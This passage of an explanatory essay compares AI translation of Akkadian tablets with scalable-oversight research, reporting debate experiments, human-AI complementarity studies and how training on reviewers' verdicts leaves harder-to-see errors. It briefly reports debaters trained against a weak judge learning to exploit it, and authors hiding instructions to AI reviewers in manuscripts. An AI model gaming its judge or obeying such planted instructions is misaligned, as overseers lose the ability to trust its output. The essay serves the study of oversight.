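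The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues considered the papers unambiguously poor. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The AI reviewers' verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

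The shortage of checkers limited the study itself, which covered only two papers because each needed graders who knew the question well and could spend days on it. A translator's draft needs the same kind of judgement, because a list of ten possible errors helps a historian little unless someone knows which ones change the meaning.

### Helping non-experts to supervise

Scalable oversight refers to attempts to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them. Researchers can test a method for this with a sandwiching experiment, a design that *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) traces to work from 2021 and 2022. A non-expert uses the method to supervise a model, and researchers compare the result with what an expert would have achieved. The experiment gets its name because the model's ability falls between the non-expert's and the expert's. Many recent tests use questions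 with known answers instead of an expert.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that the honest side can expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results that followed. Short debates didn't help people in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without a hidden text they had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

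Readers of translated tablets resemble the judges who couldn't see the text. But those texts were in English, so a judge could understand any line a debater quoted. A reader who doesn't know Akkadian could confirm that *la* appears in a line, but would have to trust someone else about what it means there.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the topics. Each person chose between two claims about a little-known development in science or technology, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some saw a debate, while others questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong claim about half the time.

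| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The team's main result is the rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, but part of that rise could come from guessing. People so confused by a debate that they guessed would be right half the time, which is also an improvement on 41.3%. But the other two debate groups improved too. Judging from the percentages, the three groups contained 324 people, of whom 48% were right before reading a debate and 59% afterwards. The debates probably did help, but people who are wrong 41% of the time can't replace a specialist.

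*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results for claims about COVID-19. People who read debates were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

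Another approach is to show people the machine's suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked most likely, with explanations, for questions on which the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

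The tests of Ithaca and Apollo, the models for restoring Greek texts, left out this comparison. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong suggestions didn't seem to make participants do worse, but the model helped them mostly by giving them correct answers to pass on. The participants were not specialists, and they saw two candidates instead of one finished draft, so the result may not hold for an Assyriologist correcting a translation.

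Xu and colleagues also tried choosing between the person's answer and the model's on each question, based on how confident each was. This was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have been right about 78% of the time. The method failed to find those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

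These methods may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games, including one where the supervisor looked for a hidden flaw in code. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

### Where the comparison with ancient texts breaks down

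Translation from Akkadian resembles these cases in that errors can be fluent, few people can judge the work, and AI reviewers tend to miss the same things. But it also differs in ways that affect what other fields can learn from it.

The 2023 Akkadian network learned to reproduce human translations, and nothing in its training rewarded it for convincing a reader. Developers train many general models, however, partly on ratings from people or other models. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such training leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

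Suppose a system makes 100 errors, half of them easy to see and half hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50 in total. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones remain. The same reviewers now catch 9 of the 50. The number of errors they find has fallen by 82%, but the actual number has fallen by only half. Their catch rate has dropped from 50% to 18%, although they are as careful as before.

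Real training is less exact than this, but there are signs of such pressure. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, debate training led to less of this cheating than a standard method did. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, report that some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

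General chatbots that translate Akkadian also face some of this pressure. Few of the people who rate their answers are likely to know the language, so the ratings would mostly reward good English. The error rates of specialised Akkadian systems may therefore be a poor guide to how easily a chatbot's errors can be detected.

A second difference is that people in many other fields can test a result. If an agent claims that a program runs faster or that a compound kills a bacterium, someone can try it. Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing has corrected errors well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Assyriologists can rarely test a reading by experiment and may wait decades for a new fragment. Judging from ancient texts would therefore lead us to overestimate the risk of lasting errors in work that people can test easily.

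However, running experiments doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran hundreds and still drew conclusions that the results didn't support. Some questions are also too dangerous to test directly. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that help judge whether the next AI system is safe, which nobody can safely test by releasing it and watching what it does. Historians took half a century to correct the date of the treaty between Athens and Egesta, and the delay did little harm, but a mistaken safety assessment might do serious harm before anyone could correct it.

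The comparison also depends on having specialists who know better than the machine. An Assyriologist can show that a translation has dropped a "not". If AI systems produce arguments that no person can follow, which Bowkis and colleagues consider possible, nobody will be able to act as the expert in a sandwiching experiment. Computers could still check formal proofs, but not translations.

### Practices that carry over

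The practice with the best experimental support is to have checkers reach their own verdicts before they confer. Carro and colleagues put people who had read debates into groups and found that the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 started with opposing beliefs and had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. None of these judges were specialists, who might learn more from each other, but specialists would lose little by writing down their own lists of errors first.

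Good evidence also supports using human and AI checkers together. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer made the same criticism in 5.1% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues compared, not much more than two human reviewers did. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in new criticisms, while reviewers on an all-AI panel would repeat each other more. People would still have to dismiss the AI reviewer's false alarms, which made up about one in seven criticisms from even the most accurate model in the study.

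Random checks can be used for other AI work too, because the arithmetic of sampling is the same for translations, papers and computer code. Confidence-based selection failed in the study by Xu and colleagues, which is another reason to keep some checks random. Human confidence may be a better guide. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate readers who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall, but only 28% of readers were that confident.

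Random checks become less reliable when developers train a system on the checkers' verdicts. In the example above, an audit by the same reviewers would find only 9 of the 50 remaining errors. A sensible precaution is to keep some specialists' verdicts out of training and use them only to measure errors. This follows from Bowkis and colleagues' argument, but little direct evidence shows how well it works. Planted errors have a similar weakness, because a system trained to avoid visible mistakes will leave mistakes that are harder to see than the planted ones.

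Checkers in any field also need the material behind the finished work. For a translation, this is the tablet or at least the transliteration, and for a scientific paper, it is the data and code. The evidence for this is indirect but consistent. Every planted error that all the systems missed was an omission, and the AI reviewers found some of their most useful criticisms by reading code.

Checkers need to know the subject as well as the tools. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, some of which contained a defect that was not obvious. They resolved 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who rated themselves better at Python programming supervised more effectively, while those who often delegated complex tasks to AI did no better than those who seldom did. The study is small and relies on self-reported skill,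 but it does not support the idea that experience with AI can make up for not knowing the language being checked.
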